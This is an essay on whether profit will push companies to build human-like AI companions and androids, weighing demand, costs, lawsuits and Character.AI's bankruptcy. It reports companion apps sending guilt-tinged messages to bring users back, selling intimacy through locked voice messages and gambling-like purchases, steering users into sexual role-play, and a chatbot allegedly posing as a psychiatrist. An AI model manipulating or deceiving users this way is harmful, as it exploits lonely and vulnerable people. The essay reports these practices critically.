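# Whether commercial incentives will lead companies to build human-like AI companions and androids, and what that means for safety

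## What AI companions and androids are and how they are sold

AI companions are chat programs that companies sell as friends, lovers, mentors or confidants. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are among the best known, and millions of people use them. Some users become so emotionally attached to a character that they grieve if they lose it. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reports that when Luka, the company behind Replika, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distraught that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted suicide-prevention information.

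An android is a robot that looks human, with skin, a face and expressions. Few people have seen one in person, and fewer have bought one. Some observers expect companies that sell companion chatbots to move on to androids because there is money in companionship, and expect competition to lead them to drop safety measures as they do.

### Companions, assistants, robots and androids

An AI companion is a conversational AI product designed around a lasting relationship with a persistent character. General assistants like ChatGPT are chatbots sold for tasks such as drafting a letter, explaining a tax form or writing code. Their uses overlap. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how companions use stored memories, goes to two Chinese general assistants, Doubao and DeepSeek, for venting, advice about other people and playful fortune-telling as well as for tasks. Companions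 also do an assistant's work. Microsoft's Chinese companion XiaoIce had more than 230 skills by 2018, including booking concert tickets.

Researchers disagree about which products count as AI companions. Muldoon and Parke include only products whose makers want them to fill the role of a friend, partner or therapist. They leave out general-purpose models because the financial incentives behind those are "markedly different". Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The broad definition is better for asking who gets hurt, since a lonely person's bond with ChatGPT is just as real. The narrow one tracks financial incentives more closely, which makes it more useful for asking what companies will build.

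An experiment gives the broad definition some support. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used companions talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no particular character. Participants at first saw it quite differently from their own companions, but the two perceptions began to converge from the third week. Because they were already used to relating to chatbots, the finding may not apply to other people.

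A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, whatever its surface looks like. SoftBank's Pepper, which went on sale to Japanese households in 2015, has a head, arms, a tablet on its chest and wheels instead of legs. It would not be mistaken for a person, but SoftBank advertised its ability to read emotions, which is a selling point of companions. Androids are humanoid robots that also imitate a person's looks, though the line between androids and other humanoids is not sharp. Hanson Robotics' Sophia, for example, has a flexible, expressive human face but a transparent skull that shows its electronics. Companions can also have nonhuman bodies. Knox and colleagues point to the start-up Curio, which sells stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three. The term "lifelike agent" covers any artificial agent, in software or in a body, whose makers want people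 to take it for a person or relate to it as one.

### How a companion works

A companion app is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next and writes by repeating such predictions. The model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so before every reply the app assembles a hidden text containing a description of the character, some stored facts about the user, the latest part of the conversation and the user's new message. The model continues this text, and the app displays the continuation as the character's answer. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, describes the product as a language model inside three layers, which are a persona, a memory store and a set of human-like cues.

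The persona is a written description of the companion's name, age, temperament and past. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five of the most widely used companion apps screen by screen in November 2025. Nomi lets the user write the character in free-text boxes, Paradot supplies a job, a home city and a photo gallery, and HiWaifu and Linky run marketplaces of characters made by other users. Companies also choose personas with their customers in mind. XiaoIce's makers sorted millions of people by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. They found that most of the users they wanted were young women, and wrote XiaoIce as an affectionate 18-year-old girl.

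Memory makes the character seem to know the user. The app saves facts from past conversations and retrieves the ones that look relevant. Retrieval can also upset users, because a fact can be accurate and still unwelcome. The participant in *Before Bringing It Up* who vents to general assistants reported bad experiences with the assistants' memory "every three or four days". The paper proposes putting each candidate memory through five checks in a fixed order before the model writes anything. A memory that fails one check cannot make up for it on another.

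Companion apps also use cues that make them seem human. Replika shows an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. Court documents from a Texas case in December 2024, which Rijo summarises, list the cues at Character.AI: typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a message. These cues make the user more likely to read the output as coming from a person but, as Rijo remarks, don't improve the answer.

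Finally, the app can start the conversation. A timer or some event prompts the model to write a message, which arrives as a phone notification. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined nudged people to come back, sometimes with messages that expressed worry about their absence. Replika also keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026), a design for household AI, describes proactive contact as the key capability that separates companionship from passive response, and as the one most likely to overstep.

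### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained that key words in the user's sentence triggered rules for taking the sentence apart, and that the program built its reply from the pieces. In the best-known version it played a psychotherapist, who can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, not a chatbot. People confided in it anyway. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's later account of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and still started conversing with it. The title of an IEEE Spectrum article, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's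 First Chatbot*, indicates that users also wanted to be alone with it. The readiness to see understanding in a simple program is still called the ELIZA effect.

Microsoft released the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) distinguishes such "social chatbots", designed to meet a need for communication, affection and belonging, from earlier programs, which were mostly built to pass for human in a test. XiaoIce's engineers chose to maximise conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before the user leaves. This is a measure of engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a figure of 23, averaged over one to six months to avoid rewarding tricks that only prolong a single chat. The makers also claimed 660 million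 users, but according to Rijo, the operator has never had that figure audited.

Replika followed in 2017. Its founder had earlier trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. In April 2020, when much of the world was under pandemic restrictions, the app had half a million downloads, its largest monthly gain up to then. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in 2022. It let users write the characters themselves, and by May 2026 they had written more than 18 million.

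Since then, general assistants have also become companions, partly because users began treating them that way. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Companies have also encouraged this use. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added companion characters to its general assistant, Grok, including one that steered users towards sexually explicit role-play.

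### Where the money comes from

Most companion apps are free to start and charge for more. Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99 a month. Rijo cites research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that puts paying subscribers below 5% of users across the category. A flat subscription gives a company reason to foster a relationship that the user is reluctant to end. It does not reward long sessions as such, because the fee is the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, and every reply adds to the company's computing costs.

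A company's monthly margin per user can be written as S + h(r − c), where S is average subscription income per user, h is monthly hours of use, r is what the company earns per hour from advertising and small purchases, and c is the computing cost of an hour. If 5% of users pay $10 a month, S is 50 cents. If users average an hour a day and the app earns nothing else, the company loses money once computing costs more than about 1.7 cents an hour. Longer use raises the margin only if r is larger than c, or if the extra hours turn more people into subscribers.

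All five apps in Rauh and colleagues' study make money from in-app purchases of a virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent. Users spend the currency on items for the character or on better generated content. Linky users can also spend it on random card draws, which the researchers class as gambling. Three of the apps give users some currency for their first visit of the day, and Linky puts that reward on its subscription page. Some purchases are offered as part of the relationship with the character. Muldoon and Parke describe locked voice messages that arrived unrequested, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time".

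Advertising ties income to use most directly. HiWaifu earns money each time a user opens a chat by playing a full-screen video advertisement, and other companies now sell advertising placements inside the conversation. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment manager Ark Invest that companion apps take in about three cents per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising like that on social media could increase this fivefold. The business barely existed when Ark made this projection, but it indicates why a company with many free users would be tempted to sell advertising.

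Conversations are also valuable as data. When the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in Character.AI in March 2023, its partner Sarah Wang praised companies that create a "magical data feedback loop", in which users' chats improve the model and the better model attracts more chats. This loop gives a company reason to encourage longer use only while it trains its own models. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reported that by 2025 Character.AI was relying more on freely available models. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts and voice recordings in a sale of the business, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

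A large platform can do without any of this income. Grok's companions don't need to make a profit if they bring people to Grok and keep them there, and a company with other revenue can cover the computing cost for years. How much it gains from long conversations depends on how the rest of its business makes money.

Muldoon and Parke use the term "engagement–wellbeing paradox" to describe how a company that promises to relieve loneliness can profit by prolonging it. They accept that the interests of company and user partly coincide, since people pay for what they value. The paradox is strongest where income rises with each visit or hour of use. It is less obvious under a flat fee, but the company still needs customers who never feel ready to leave.

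### Two claims about where this leads

The claim that profit and private demand will produce lifelike agents, first in software and then in human-looking bodies, has three readings that differ greatly in strength. One is that at least one firm will build them. This has already happened in software, where the analytics company Appfigures counted 337 companion apps earning money in mid-2025. For androids, it would take only one manufacturer with enough buyers to stay in business.

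The claim that companies will build AI companions can also mean that the leading firms will build them. That would matter far more for safety, because a feature inside ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in 2025, would reach people who never went looking for a companion. The evidence so far is mixed. xAI has built companions into its main product, while Microsoft spun XiaoIce off as a separate company in 2020.

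Or it can mean that most people will use lifelike agents, a claim that depends heavily on how its terms are defined. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI "companion" at least once, but only 33% used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or practising conversation. Trying a chatbot is also very different from living with an android, so evidence that people do the first is only weak evidence that they will do the second.

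The other claim is that competition will weaken safeguards, meaning design choices or rules that limit harm at some cost to the seller, such as age checks, responses to users in crisis, limits on sexual content, and physical safety tests for robots. On this view, a company that adopts them loses customers to one that does not. This could be true or false whether or not anyone ever sells a convincing android. The strength of the pressure should depend partly on the revenue model. A subscription business loses almost no immediate income when it ends a conversation with a distressed user, whereas an app funded by advertising loses income for every hour of conversation it cuts short.

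## The case that demand and profit will produce lifelike agents

The fullest early argument that people will want artificial partners, and that companies will sell them, came from the computer scientist David Levy, in *Love+Sex with Robots* (2007). He expected people to fall in love with robots, have sex with them and marry them, and thought that some countries would legalise such marriages by the middle of this century. Cheok, Karunanayaka and Zhang, in *Lovotics*, credit him with bringing the subject into academic research. Some founders of companion companies now make similar forecasts, as do some people who dread the result. The argument they share has four premises:

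1. Many people want company, sex or care, and would accept them from a lifelike agent.
2. The technology is becoming good enough and cheap enough to sell.
3. One willing seller is enough, so other companies cannot prevent it by refusing.
4. No law, cost or taboo will stop that seller.

If all four are true, at least one firm will build lifelike agents. The leading firms may not, because a large company has more to lose and needs a larger market to make the risk worthwhile. Most people may not use the agents either, since that would require demand from people who already have friends and partners.

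### Who wants an artificial partner

Levy started from the idea that "almost everyone wants someone to love, but many people have no one." He dedicated the book to "Anthony", an MIT student who had tried having girlfriends but preferred computers, and to everyone like him.

Levy also told Charles Choi in *Humans Marrying Robots?* (2008) that a robot wouldn't need real feelings to find customers, because clients pay prostitutes knowing that they don't love them. Clients' reasons for paying, such as variety or sex without commitment, would apply to robots too. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a prostitute's client is still paying for a person. Levy's better evidence was that some brothels in Japan and South Korea already charged as much for a doll as for a human prostitute.

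Levy's case for care robots relied on ageing populations and on the Japan Robot Association's forecast that domestic robots would bring in $14 billion a year in Japan by 2010 and $40 billion by 2025. But the person who pays for care is often not the person who receives it. Levy describes the Wakamaru, a three-foot talking robot that Japanese families used mainly to keep an eye on elderly parents at home. Such customers are buying supervision and may not mind whether the robot looks human.

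Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the demand in broader terms in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and "demand for meaningfully more", perhaps 15. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* matched the lower figure to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, but noted that other surveys differ. The argument depends more on the higher figure, and a person who wants 15 friends doesn't necessarily want an artificial one. Zuckerberg thought that AI would probably not replace physical connections, according to FlowingData's (2025) transcript. According to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*, he also said that society had yet to find the "value" in AI girlfriends and therapists.

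Justin McLeod, then chief executive of the dating app Hinge, objected in Fortune (2025) that AI friends undermine human connection, and compared them to fatty food. Hinge sells introductions to humans, so he had a stake too. Fatty food sells well, so his comparison also implies that there is demand for AI friends.

Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, presents her product as a remedy for loneliness and polarisation. "What's more powerful than A.I.?" she asked the journalist Anna Wiener, whose report is quoted in Freethought Blogs' *The danger of the increasing use of AI companions*. Tangermann's *Replika CEO* reports that Kuyda, asked about users who marry their chatbots, said that it was fine if it made them happier in the long run. The creator of Kindroid, another companion app, told Wiener it was "already a foregone conclusion" that AIs would become people's friends, confidants and lovers.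 These statements are poor evidence of what the public wants, because the people making them sell the products, but they are much better evidence that companies are willing to supply AI companions.

Survey results are more mixed. *AI Companion Piece*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the survey of American teenagers that Rauh and colleagues cite. About half used an AI companion at least a few times a month, and 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. But only 8% reported romantic or flirtatious use, and 80% of users put their human friendships first. Jasmine Sun's *AI friends too cheap to meter*, on jasmi.news, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own research on adults found that emotional conversations and companionship make up 2–3% of chats. A small share of chats can still involve many people, because someone who mostly asks for help with work may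 confide in the chatbot once a month.

Not all users are lonely, either. Replika has said that 42% of its users are married or in a relationship. Wiener interviewed Adrianne Brookins, a married mother of three, who sometimes spent 40 hours a week talking to a companion modelled on the monster hunter from the *Witcher* novels. So there is enough demand to keep some sellers in business. Demand would look much weaker if most people who try a companion left once the novelty wore off, or stayed only while it was free.

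### Why likeness might be what sells

Lonely people could turn to pets, diaries or television series, so the argument also needs a reason why they would choose something humanlike. Makers of robotic pets had found in market research that the pets sold better the more they looked and behaved like real animals, and Levy inferred that people would likewise accept robots more readily the more human they seemed. He also cited Japanese roboticists who thought that people would understand a humanlike body's gestures without having to learn them.

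Levy thought that familiarity would then turn acceptance into affection. In an experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, four women posed as students and attended a course zero, one, ten or fifteen times, without speaking to anyone. When the class later saw their photographs, students liked the women more the more often they had attended. The psychologist Robert Zajonc found the same effect when he showed people photographs of strangers up to 25 times. A companion that is always available can provide as much exposure as the user allows. If the effect carries over, people who don't want an artificial partner at first could come to want one through use. Zuckerberg similarly said that AI relationships would become more compelling as a "personalization loop" took hold, according to Marcus (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says don't worry about loneliness epidemic*.

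Language may matter more than looks in making an agent seem lifelike. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, points out that nobody has direct access to another person's mind. People effortlessly infer that others are conscious from what they say, remember and do. A program that talks fluently and remembers past conversations supplies the same evidence. Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's relationships with machines for more than 40 years, told Wiener that humans are "deeply programmed" to feel that someone is there.

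Knowing how a program works doesn't always stop people from treating it as a person. Sun gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google employee who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, after it told him it feared being turned off. Weizenbaum's secretary had likewise watched him write ELIZA. Brookins knows that the monster hunter isn't real, and plays along as she would with a character in a story. People can evidently respond to a program as a social partner without believing it is one, as Levy predicted when he told Choi that they would fall in love with a "convincing simulation".

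The effect isn't universal, though. The Freethought Blogs writer chose a companion presented as a well-read librarian, found that she talked about books like someone who had only read a summary, and soon gave up. Hwang and colleagues' experiment with a characterless chatbot also provides some evidence that a carefully written character adds little. If so, companies investing in faces and skin may gain little over those selling a plain assistant. A direct test would give two groups the same model, one with human cues and one without, and compare how many people kept using it and paid for it. If the plain version did as well, people would be paying for attentive conversation, and the argument for human-looking bodies would lose its main support.

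### Good enough and cheap enough

Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded the company behind Pi, a conversational assistant. In August 2025 he predicted the arrival of "seemingly conscious AI", meaning a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. He thought developers could build one with existing techniques and others that would mature within two to three years. The system would need fluent language, an empathetic personality, long and accurate memory, and consistent claims about its own experiences. Developers could also give it a sense of self, apparent desires and the freedom to set and pursue goals. None of this requires training an expensive new model, because a developer can rent an existing model, write instructions in plain English and connect it to ordinary software.

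Suleyman called the result "inevitable and unwelcome", and much of his essay asks companies not to build it. He also insisted that such a system wouldn't emerge by accident, since someone would have to combine the ingredients on purpose. He therefore considers it inevitable because so many people could do this, including, by his account, anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits. He writes that because such a system can be built in the next few years, it probably will be. That conclusion also requires people to have a reason to build it, and the demand for companions gives them one.

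Francesca Rossi, an AI ethicist at IBM, thinks that AI systems could also come to seem like people unintentionally. She argues that developers add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and that together these features make a system seem conscious. If she is right, the leading firms would have to give up useful features to keep their assistants from seeming like people. That is much harder to ask of them than deciding not to combine the features, which would be enough if Suleyman is right.

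It's too early to judge Suleyman's forecast, which runs until August 2028, but Levy's can now be checked. He wrote that by 2020 androids would be "utterly convincing" in appearance and movement, and that almost nobody a few feet away would be able to tell them from people. He had been impressed by Repliee Q1, an android that the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro exhibited in Japan in 2005. It had 42 actuators, the devices that move a robot's parts, and Ishiguro believed that an android could pass for human for five to ten seconds, or perhaps ten minutes in a carefully chosen situation. Levy also expected women's magazines to be running articles about sex with robots by 2014. The first realistic sex robots have been on the market for less than ten years, according to Vreeman in *Intimacy and AI*.

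Levy was more accurate about the order of events. He suggested that artificial partners might first appear online, where people were already falling in love with people they had never met, and companion apps support his prediction. He told Choi that it was only a small step from chatting with someone who claims to be a 26-year-old woman to chatting with a program.

The two forecasts probably differ largely because of who pays for development. Companion apps run on language models that companies built mainly for other purposes, but androids have no such subsidy for their faces and skin. Levy expected rich buyers and rental businesses to pay for the early models, and rising sales to then bring prices down, as they had for home cinema. The Washington Times (2009) reported the same hope and noted that Frederic Kaplan, who helped program Sony's robot dog Aibo, was sceptical of forecasts like Levy's.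 Sales may not rise until prices fall, so a product can stay expensive for decades.

### One willing seller, and nothing in the way

In software, it's hard to dispute that one willing seller is enough to keep human-like companions available. There are hundreds of companion apps, and when a company leaves the market, the demand remains and other companies can still rent the same models. At least one company has also been willing to sell lifelike bodies for years. Abyss Creations makes the RealDoll, which it says began as an idea for a realistic, posable mannequin. The company says that public reaction pushed it to make the doll sexually functional, and that AI and robotics were the natural next step.

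Levy thought a ban on robot prostitution would mostly change who did the selling, and he wondered whether the Mafia would try to control the manufacture of sex robots. That worry is reasonable for software, which one person can copy and distribute, but less convincing for androids, because they need motors, sensors, spare parts and repairs, and therefore suppliers that a government can find.

Taboos may not last either. Levy compared marriage to robots with interracial and same-sex marriage, which many people once found unthinkable. The computer scientist Adrian Cheok made the same comparison at a 2016 conference in London, where other experts were sceptical, Fortune (2016) reported. The comparison shows that attitudes to marriage can change quickly, but the campaigns for interracial and same-sex marriage succeeded on behalf of couples who already wanted to marry, so their success is little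 guide to how many people would want a robot. Levy also lists sceptics who turned out to be wrong, from opponents of Darwin to those who thought computers couldn't play real chess, but he leaves out sceptics who turned out to be right.

Sun argues that only price and stigma kept people from paying for friends, and that cheap chatbots have removed both. But chatbots may have only hidden the stigma, because people can keep a companion on a phone secret, whereas any guest would see an android in the living room.

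The premise that nothing stops the seller would be doubtful if governments could shut down small sellers as well as large ones, or if app stores and payment companies refused to deal with them. A single company's withdrawal wouldn't weaken it much.

### From "some people want it" to an industry

Demand supports a business only if enough people will pay more than the product costs. A company breaks even when N × m = F, where N is the number of customers, m is the yearly margin on each customer and F is the yearly cost of staff and development. Suppose a small team running an app costs $500,000 a year and makes $6 a month from each subscriber after computing costs. It needs about 7,000 subscribers to break even. An android manufacturer that spends $50 million a year and makes $5,000 on each robot has to sell 10,000 robots every year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an app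 can survive on a tiny minority of people that might be too small to sustain a factory.

Low development costs also hurt sellers, because if anyone with a laptop can build a companion, competitors can copy a successful one and push m down. Users' reluctance to lose a character that has learned about them gives a company some protection. Still, we can be more confident that companions will exist than that any particular company will get rich from them.

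The best evidence that demand can move a leading firm comes from OpenAI. In 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users had grown attached to, with GPT-5, which was terser and handled risky conversations more cautiously. Users campaigned to get the old model back, and one homeless user wrote of losing an only friend overnight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then announced that the company would restore some of the "personality" and allow erotica for verified adults. That autumn, Anthropic took the opposite approach and instructed its assistant, Claude, to tell overly attached users that it couldn't be their main source of support. Sun reports an angry backlash and puts Claude's share of the consumer market at about 1%, but a company that sells mainly to businesses can tolerate that. Whether a leading firm gives users what they ask for seems to depend on how much it relies on consumers.

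One critic, who wants governments to restrict AI companions, has described in detail how they could spread to most people. He expected apps to offer lifelike pictures, voices, memory and tailored personalities within two to three years, because none of these needed a scientific breakthrough. He imagines a young man who struggles to find a girlfriend, tries an AI one and stops looking. After a year the man leaves it, but real dates disappoint him by comparison, and he eventually returns to a companion that has since improved. A company that encouraged him to meet people would lose him to one that didn't. The critic's story doesn't require androids, and he wasn't confident that even live video chat would arrive within those two to three years.

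He is about 75% confident that rapid, unregulated growth of AI partners would harm society as badly as unregulated social media has, and he fears that governments will again act only once millions of people are attached to the product. The 75% is his confidence in the harm if the industry grows, not in the growth itself. He acknowledges that he isn't a psychologist and relies on what seems like common sense to him. The comparison with social media is also weaker for growth than for harm. As thezvi points out, people join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a companion is no better for having other users. Each customer has to want one for their own reasons, so the evidence to look for would be regular use among people with partners and close friends.

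## The case that the market will stop short of them

Sceptics expect lifelike agents to cost too much, attract too much trouble or find too few buyers. Their favourite example is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Finance.ua's *Перший гучний крах ШІ-стартапу. Чому Character. ai продають* reports that Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called this the first failure of a big-name AI start-up. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler called it "exactly what critics of AI have been saying would happen".

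Sceptics argue that long, intimate chats cost more to provide than users pay for them, and that lawsuits and nervous business partners make intimacy expensive to sell. They also argue that most buyers want work done, which doesn't require a human face or a personality, and that the large companies that could afford to build lifelike agents have the most to lose from a scandal.

### What a long conversation costs

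Most internet businesses become cheaper to run per user as they grow. The cost per user falls much less for a companion app, because the company pays for computing every time a character replies. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes a business in which "demand can rise much faster than profit". Finance.ua reports an estimate that Character.AI earned about 44 cents per active user in August 2026 and spent 58 cents on computing alone. Koebler writes that the company also blamed its legal costs, but acknowledged in court papers that the business was unsustainable even without them.

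Character.AI's attempts to close the gap made the product worse. In May 2026, 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described users angry about advertisements, tighter limits on free use and the replacement of models they liked. One user said the new model felt "lobotomized". People who post complaints on Reddit are angrier than the average user, so the posts don't show how many people left. But they suggest why cutting costs is harder for a companion than for a search engine. Users notice when a character they know starts talking differently, and an advertisement interrupts the feeling of being with someone.

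The usual reply is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Sacra reports that in January 2026 Character.AI and its infrastructure partners halved the cost of each token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. If they halved it again, and use and income stayed the same, the 58 cents would fall to 29, leaving 15 cents per user for salaries, lawyers and everything else. But companies may spend the savings on making characters more lifelike. Character.AI was promoting animated video of its characters while it rationed free text chats, and video takes far more computing than text. Cheaper computing will therefore help companies that sell only text more than companies that compete on realism.

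Smaller models help as well. Chai, a rival app, reached about $40 million in annual recurring revenue partly by using its own small models, according to Sacra, while Replika earns more per user because it relies more on subscriptions. We can't tell from these comparisons whether Chai or Replika makes a profit.

App makers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sacra's *Character.AI pivots from models to product* explains that these give a company a usable base without a large research team. But Character.AI still went bankrupt after switching to open models, which PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports came from DeepSeek, Meta and others. Downloading a model saves the cost of training it, but the company still has to pay to run it for millions of users.

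The cost argument is strongest against large free services. If an hour of chat costs three cents in computing, a subscriber who talks to a character for five hours a day costs Character.AI $4.50 a month and pays it $9.99, which leaves a margin even after an app store takes its commission. The service becomes unprofitable because many more people use it without paying. An app that admitted only subscribers would avoid most of that expense, but it would be much smaller and would have to persuade people to pay before they had grown attached to a character.

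### What it costs to sell intimacy

According to CBS News, Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, attributed its problems to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Families of teenagers who harmed or killed themselves after using the app had sued, as had several states. A company that loses money every month depends on its investors, so lawsuits can put it out of business before any court awards damages. Citing Adams's sworn declaration, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. According to Finance.ua, the company approached 28 possible partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable. The Israeli news site ynet concluded that low income, heavy computing costs and tightening regulation had made the business model impossible for an independent company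 (*הבטיחה לשנות את העולם, הסתבכה עם צעירים שהתאבדו*).

A companion company also depends on businesses that can refuse to deal with it. Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry, payment processors decide whose subscriptions they will handle, and advertisers choose where to appear. A company that rents its model also depends on the model's owner. Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI* warns that "a provider decision can change product economics overnight", since the provider sets prices, usage limits and content rules.

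American prudishness about erotica is a doubtful explanation for Character.AI's end, though the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny gave it part of the blame (*Týden s technologiemi*). The lawsuits that CBS News describes concern self-harm, suicide and a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, and a more relaxed attitude to sex wouldn't have prevented any of them.

Advertisers have been less wary than the argument predicts. Rijo reports that Character.AI's monthly advertising income grew fivefold in just over a year, and PYMNTS lists Yelp and Webtoon among the early buyers. Much of the legal risk also came from selling to children, and a company that manages to keep them out would avoid that part.

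The more important reply is that other sellers will replace those that leave. A court can't collect more than a company owns, so a tiny firm with no reputation has much less to fear from a lawsuit than a famous one. According to Sacra, apps such as JanitorAI and DreamGF reach users quickly by adding characters and looser moderation to another company's model. 404 Media found whole Reddit communities looking for alternatives to Character.AI, so these apps have customers to gain. If replacing sellers is the main effect of legal pressure, it will move some users to less careful companies without reducing demand.

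Sacra doubts that these apps can grow, though. It calls them "easy to launch, but hard to scale into durable businesses", because every long role-play session adds to the fees they owe the model's owner. Lawsuits may therefore keep the industry small and scattered without ending it. Payment processors could do more, since obscure apps need to collect subscriptions as much as famous ones do, but they might refuse only the sellers that embarrass them rather than the whole category.

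### Buyers who want work done

Even if companies could sell lifelike agents cheaply and safely, most customers may want something else. ynet contrasts OpenAI, which markets its customisable chatbots as tools for productivity and technical help, with companies whose products simulate feelings and attract young, vulnerable users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own research found that only a small share of chats are for companionship, which also suggests that most people open a chatbot because they have a task. Contrary Research's *character ai* found that eight of the 50 most used generative AI apps in March 2024 were companions, a respectable number for a new kind of product but still a minority.

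The same reasoning applies to robots. A warehouse wants boxes moved and a family may want its laundry folded, and silicone skin helps with neither. Some roboticists doubt that humanoids will be able to do even this work soon. Rodney Brooks, for example, is sceptical that today's designs will learn to use their hands well. Even if they do, customers would have no reason to pay extra for a face, and some would find a nearly human one unsettling, so robots could become a very large industry without many androids being sold.

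The argument's weakness is that people don't use general assistants only for their advertised purpose. A speaker on Lawfare, a website about law and security, distinguished worrying stories about children and role-playing characters like those on Character.AI from stories about children and ChatGPT or similar "work-coded bots", which a child might open to do homework. The adults who campaigned for the return of GPT-4o had also become attached to a product that OpenAI sold as a general assistant. A company can therefore supply companionship without advertising it, and perhaps without intending to.

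My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, is an example of how quickly a chatbot can spread when people don't have to look for it. Contrary Research reports that 150 million users sent it more than 10 billion messages in the two months after its launch in February 2023. That is about 67 messages each, or roughly one a day, which looks more like curiosity than attachment, though the average could hide a minority who talked to it for hours.

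The strength of this argument depends on how much it costs to make a product seem human. In software it costs almost nothing, because a developer can produce a warmer personality by changing a few lines of instructions. This doesn't raise the price for users who only want a spreadsheet fixed, so the company has little financial reason to leave it out. An android's face and skin, however, add to the price of every unit. Indifferent buyers are therefore a serious obstacle to androids but hardly any obstacle to friendly chatbots.

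### Large companies with a name to protect

A company that earns its money from search, office software or theme parks would gain little from selling AI companions and could damage the rest of its business if a companion harmed a child. On this view, the companies best able to pay for the computing are the least willing to enter the market, or the quickest to leave it. Microsoft's separation from XiaoIce in 2020 is at least consistent with this.

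Large companies' treatment of Character.AI also suggests that the market may stop short of human-like companions. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and rehired its founders, according to Finance.ua, but didn't take over the app. PYMNTS reports that large companies made at least six such deals, known as "reverse acquihires", between early 2024 and August 2025, and that the start-ups left behind often struggled to survive. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that Disney later offered jobs to 66 of Character.AI's employees, at a planned cost of $60 million a year, and $20 million for another non-exclusive licence. Disney evidently valued the people more than the software, and it didn't bid for the users.

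Other explanations are possible. The app was losing millions of dollars a month, so a careful buyer would have avoided it even if no family had sued. Disney also owns some of the best-known characters in the world, and ynet expects it to build the conversation technology into its own products. Disney may have wanted talking characters without Character.AI's users and lawsuits.

Companies can also use companions to bring people to their other products, and a companion that does this, like those in Grok, needn't make a profit itself. Finance.ua points out that Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and Mint reports that xAI and Meta had both taken an interest in Character.AI. Some companies evidently fear scandal less than others, and one large company can reach hundreds of millions of people.

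Large companies can also supply the market without selling companions themselves. Meta publishes open models, and Character.AI ran on some of them. Anyone with a copy can keep using it whatever Meta later decides about its own products. This weakens what would otherwise be the sceptics' strongest argument, that small companies can't afford to sell companions and large ones don't want to.

### When the company fails and the product survives

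Koebler's reading of Character.AI as a failed business is hard to dispute as far as investors are concerned. They valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026 it agreed to sell its app and ongoing business for $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. That price is about 2.5% of the 2023 valuation.

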